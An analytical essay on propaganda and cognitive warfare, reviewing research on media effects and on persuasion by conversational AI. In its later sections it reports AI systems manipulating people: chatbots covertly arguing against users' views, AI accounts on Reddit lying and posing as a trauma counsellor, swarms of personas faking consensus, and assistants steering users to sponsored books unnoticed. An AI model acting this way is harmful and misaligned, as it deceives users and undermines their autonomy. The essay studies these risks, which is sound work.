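Messages should matter more where people have fewer sources of news than American voters do. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary elections, only one national television channel was independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared areas with and without access and estimated that the channel cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points. That is far more than campaign contact usually achieves, but part of the reason may be that the party was only months old and few voters can have been loyal to it.

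An attacker can seldom create such conditions in another country. Governments that control their own media can usually block foreign broadcasts, and in open societies a foreign message competes with all the other media people follow. Defenders can also close channels once a conflict begins. *Donetsk May Tell*, a reply to Maschmeyer and colleagues, argues that later restrictions on broadcasting in Ukraine weaken their conclusion that television is the more effective medium. An attacker probably has its best chances in occupied territory, where it controls the transmitters, and in the first hours of a crisis, when nobody has reliable information.

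Fear can change behaviour even when people doubt what they hear. In a conflict like Mozambique's, a family told that insurgents are an hour away may flee without fully believing the warning, because staying would be disastrous if it were true. Studies of voting cannot show how often this happens.

War can also make persuasion harder, because people are especially unlikely to trust an invader. In a field experiment in Taiwan that Bateman and colleagues cite, pro-Beijing media backfired among people who already viewed China negatively or associated the outlet with its government. A Chinese attack on Taiwan would presumably add many people to that group.

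Much of cognitive warfare is aimed at enemy combatants rather than the public. In his article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Livieratos writes that combatants, especially commanders, are its main targets in conventional war. An average effect across thousands of voters doesn't show whether a forged order or a false radar track would deceive one general. A voter can ignore a doubtful message with little consequence, but a commander may have to act before he can check it. However, he has trained staff, his own reconnaissance and every reason to expect deception.

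Researchers have tested at least one aim of propaganda other than persuasion, which is to divide the public. Eady and colleagues found no sign that IRA posts made users see the candidates as further apart, but Peisakhin and Rozenas found that Russian television pushed Ukrainians towards opposite extremes. An attacker who wanted a divided Ukraine could therefore have benefited even where the average vote did not change. None of these studies measured whether propaganda delayed a government's decisions or made them worse.

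### Misplaced fear and unmeasurable success

Gavin Wilde, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks Americans' fear of foreign propaganda is misplaced. He argues in *From Panic to Policy* (2024) that if scholars with large datasets cannot agree on how media change people's attitudes, foreign propagandists are unlikely to understand it any better. The propagandists' success seems to depend on conditions they did not create, such as existing distrust of a country's institutions. Wilde notes that the United States spent hundreds of millions of dollars on propaganda in Afghanistan and elsewhere, with mixed results.

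Wilde also thinks that alarm is itself harmful. It lets politicians blame foreigners for domestic failures, and can reduce faith in democracy and increase support for restricting speech. It can also lead democracies to copy their adversaries, as when US Central Command reportedly ran a small network of fake social media profiles.

Wilde's argument is a good reason to doubt that states can steer foreign opinion at will. It is a weaker reason to think that they cannot do harm, because a propagandist who wants disorder does not need to predict its exact form. Wilde himself cites historical research suggesting that covert interventions, including the release of scandalous material about candidates, may have affected election results. He writes about democracy in peacetime, so he does not settle what deception can do on a battlefield.

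Livieratos thinks wartime effects may be real but unmeasurable, and wants supporters of cognitive warfare to admit this instead of promising better metrics. But programs that can't prove their effects may lose funding. Congress cut the US military's budget for information operations by 74% between 2009 and 2015, partly because it was hard to track how effectively the money was spent.

He is right that an effect can exist without being measurable. But the same defence could be made of a programme that achieves nothing, so it doesn't justify confidence in either direction. Some practitioners are less pessimistic about measurement. Bryant's *Illustrative Examples of How to Measure Influence Operations* sets out experimental and statistical methods. *Twelve (Mis)Steps from Sober Assessments*, written for the Information Professionals Association, says that policy would probably prevent randomized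 field experiments, but maintains that analysts have sometimes convincingly attributed effects to military information operations.

The research on minimal effects refutes the idea that a state can reliably change how a large foreign public votes by flooding its social media with posts, at least where voters have firm loyalties and many other sources of information. It is compatible with the claim that years of broadcasting can strengthen a sympathetic minority, which the Ukrainian evidence supports. The election experiments did not test whether an attacker can panic civilians under fire, deceive a headquarters or delay a cabinet's decision by a crucial day. Both proponents who rely on those possibilities and sceptics who dismiss them need evidence from those settings.

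## Does conversational AI remove the limits?

The campaigns in those studies sent messages that people could ignore but not answer. Conversational AI, a language model that exchanges messages with a person, can respond to each objection, and one operator can run thousands of conversations at once. In experiments it changes opinions much more than advertisements do, and more than skilled human persuaders do. Getting people to discuss politics with it outside an experiment is harder, and there is little evidence so far that campaigns or states have managed this on a large scale.

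### The argument from 2023

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded* that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown. They responded to predictions that AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing and tailor it to each reader.

On quantity, they argued that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories already cost almost nothing to produce, and most go unnoticed. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, accounts for most of the reading. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country, but they are more popular in more corrupt ones. Any additional false stories would also compete for the same limited attention.

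On quality, they pointed out that forgers have had Photoshop for decades and that most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, where they would seldom see a better fake. AI can also help journalists, and reliable news is far more common than misinformation. For the net effect to be harmful, AI would therefore have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news. That comparison covers everything people read, though, and an attacker who wants to change opinion on a single treaty has a much smaller task.

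On personalisation, they noted that targeted political advertising has small effects and that language models had little information about individual users. AI also did not lower the cost of reaching people, which they considered the real bottleneck.

They acknowledged that their evidence came mostly from rich democracies with competitive media. In a footnote, they also set aside chatbots that pose as real people, form relationships with users and then feed them misinformation, because this was "entirely speculative at the moment".

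Simon and Altay (2025) returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, after the 2024 elections, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. They concluded that the large effects people had predicted from AI did not appear, and that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more. This is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but those forecasts were mainly about deepfakes, targeted advertising and misinformation, so the elections hardly tested persuasion by conversation.

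### What a conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade more than 42,000 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statements again. The leading models shifted the average rating by about 9 to 12 points relative to a control group. Because this is a change in the average rating, a 10-point shift does not mean that 10% of participants changed sides.

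The models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than through a fixed 200-word message, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence helped most, raising its average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring its arguments to the participant added only 0.43 points. The small gain from tailoring counts against Green's view that personal data are central to cognitive warfare, although such data could still help an attacker decide whom to contact.

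The researchers also improved a small open model by having a second model pick the most persuasive of several replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. An attacker would therefore not need a leading company's system.

Other experiments have mostly found that AI persuades people, but not always that conversation makes it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in a sample of 19,145 people. Argyle (2025) found that neither conversation nor targeting had much more effect than a single generic message.

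Opinions about well-known candidates seem harder to change. In a study published in Nature in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, this was about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters more than two points towards him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard so much about both candidates. Kalla and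 Broockman explain the failure of late campaigning in the same way.

### Debaters, canvassers and donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved participants on a 100-point scale, and how much further AI moved them.

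| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

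Mercier's theory predicts that good arguments persuade, so it can explain part of this result. But inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. Few people could check the roughly 37 factual claims that the AI made in a typical conversation.

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

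AI can also change what people do, at least when little is at stake. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

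In April 2026, several of the same researchers reported that AI conversations had raised the share of people signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But across two experiments with 14,779 people, they found no sign that effects on attitudes predicted effects on behaviour. An attacker may therefore change what people do without changing their attitudes, or the reverse. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found that participants judged AI advisers more convincing than human ones but made much the same donation decisions whether they had advice from AI, a person or nobody. Signing a petition is also far easier and safer than deserting an army or protesting against a wartime government.

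### Conspiracy theories and warnings

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models substantially raised belief when they argued for the theory and substantially lowered it when they argued against it. Debunking, however, produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of promoting the theory.

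All these participants were undecided, and Mercier expects propaganda to work on such people. But in the 2026 contest with human persuaders, 48% of those who initially opposed the position AI was defending ended up supporting it. Those conversations were about British policy questions, on which many people probably have no firm views.

Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards offer little protection against a state that runs its own model.

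Warnings help somewhat. In a US survey experiment with 2,144 people, researchers warned some participants that ChatGPT might be biased, then had them discuss economic policy with it briefly. The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), so most of the effect remained. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) also found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade makes it less persuasive. However, *Just the Facts* (2026) reports no detectable loss of persuasion when researchers told participants that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy belief. A covert operation would not warn its targets, so governments would have to warn people in advance.

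### What is left of the 2023 argument

Simon, Altay and Mercier expected AI to do little to make persuasion more effective, mainly because of research into advertisements and other fixed messages. The experiments overturn that expectation, showing large effects among people who spend ten minutes talking to a chatbot. They support the three researchers' doubts about personalisation, but they do not test the claim that reach is the main limit on persuasion, because the experimenters recruited and paid the participants.

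Felix Simon has since changed his emphasis. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says the difficulty is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A saving of about 25% to 50% is useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the low cost of generating text would suggest.

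### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in ordinary chatbot use. Kalla, who also worked on the canvassing experiments, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

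After eight weeks, covert persuasion had moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, or one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. If the groups were of similar size, a simple comparison between two of them has a margin of error of about 0.09 SD. The true covert effect could therefore be zero or as much as slightly over 0.1 SD, which is still only about a third of the open conversation's effect.

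Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument. If users rarely mentioned the policy, the chatbot had few chances to argue for it, so the result doesn't show that covert arguments are weak once they begin. An operator could program the chatbot to raise the subject more often, but users might then become suspicious or stop using it.

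Political campaigns that contact voters directly have trouble getting replies. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion* that when one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections had a chatbot text voters, only 1.7% of those targeted responded. Of those who responded, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about one in 300 of the voters targeted. A larger share may have had conversations as long as those in the experiments.

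Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. But investigators can only report the operations they catch, and these were early attempts. He argues that Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms and still did worse than the polls predicted. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how they would have done without the advertisements.

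### How reach shrinks the effect

Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale, 5% of the population is willing to have one, and 40% of the effect remains after a month. The average shift across the population after a month is then 10 × 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.2 points. The 5% is an assumption, but the other two figures are close to the results of the 2025 experiments. At the 1.7% response rate of the campaign texts, the shift would be about 0.07 points. If half the population took part, it would be 2 points.

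The true figure could be higher if people had repeated conversations or passed the arguments on to friends, or lower if people who volunteer for experiments are unusually open to persuasion. An attacker who needed support on one particular day could act before the effect faded, when the average shift would be 0.5 points.

The average also matters less if an attacker can choose who takes part. A 10-point shift among the officials responsible for one decision could be valuable even if national opinion stayed the same. But those officials are more likely to expect an approach from a hostile state.

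### AI swarms and popular assistants

An attacker might solve the problem of reach by sending AI personas to places where people already talk. A coordinated group of them, often called a swarm, could join online communities, chat about everyday matters for months and turn to politics only after winning people's trust. They could make a fringe opinion seem widely shared by agreeing with one another. They would look like acquaintances rather than advertisers, and people usually have more reason to trust an acquaintance. Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside much the same possibility in 2023.

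The best evidence comes from an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post their opinions and invite others to change their minds. Researchers from Zurich covertly ran AI accounts there. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. The accounts lied freely, with one posing as a trauma counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

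The experiment shows that AI accounts can find an audience without paying anyone to listen, but the forum's users had asked for counterarguments. The accounts also did not spend months building relationships or pretend to form a majority, so the experiment leaves the most worrying parts of the swarm argument untested. Platforms can make swarms harder to run by checking users' identities. A swarm's personas would still have to reach people open to persuasion, which the IRA's posts mostly failed to do in 2016.

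Posing as a human may make AI less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. The studies used everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so the result may not hold for politics.

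Popular AI assistants already have an audience of hundreds of millions of people every week. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI assistant. They were not told that a fifth of the products counted as sponsored. Assistants that tried to promote the sponsored books nearly tripled the rate at which people chose one, and most participants did not notice.

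People choosing a book want advice and rarely have strong loyalties. Kalla's covert chatbot also had regular contact with its users, but it changed their views on economic policy very little. An assistant would probably have the most influence when people ask it about something unfamiliar, such as a new treaty or what to do in an emergency. To exploit this, a hostile state would have to supply the assistant, compromise it or corrupt the information it relies on. The state would also need people to keep trusting the assistant once a conflict began.
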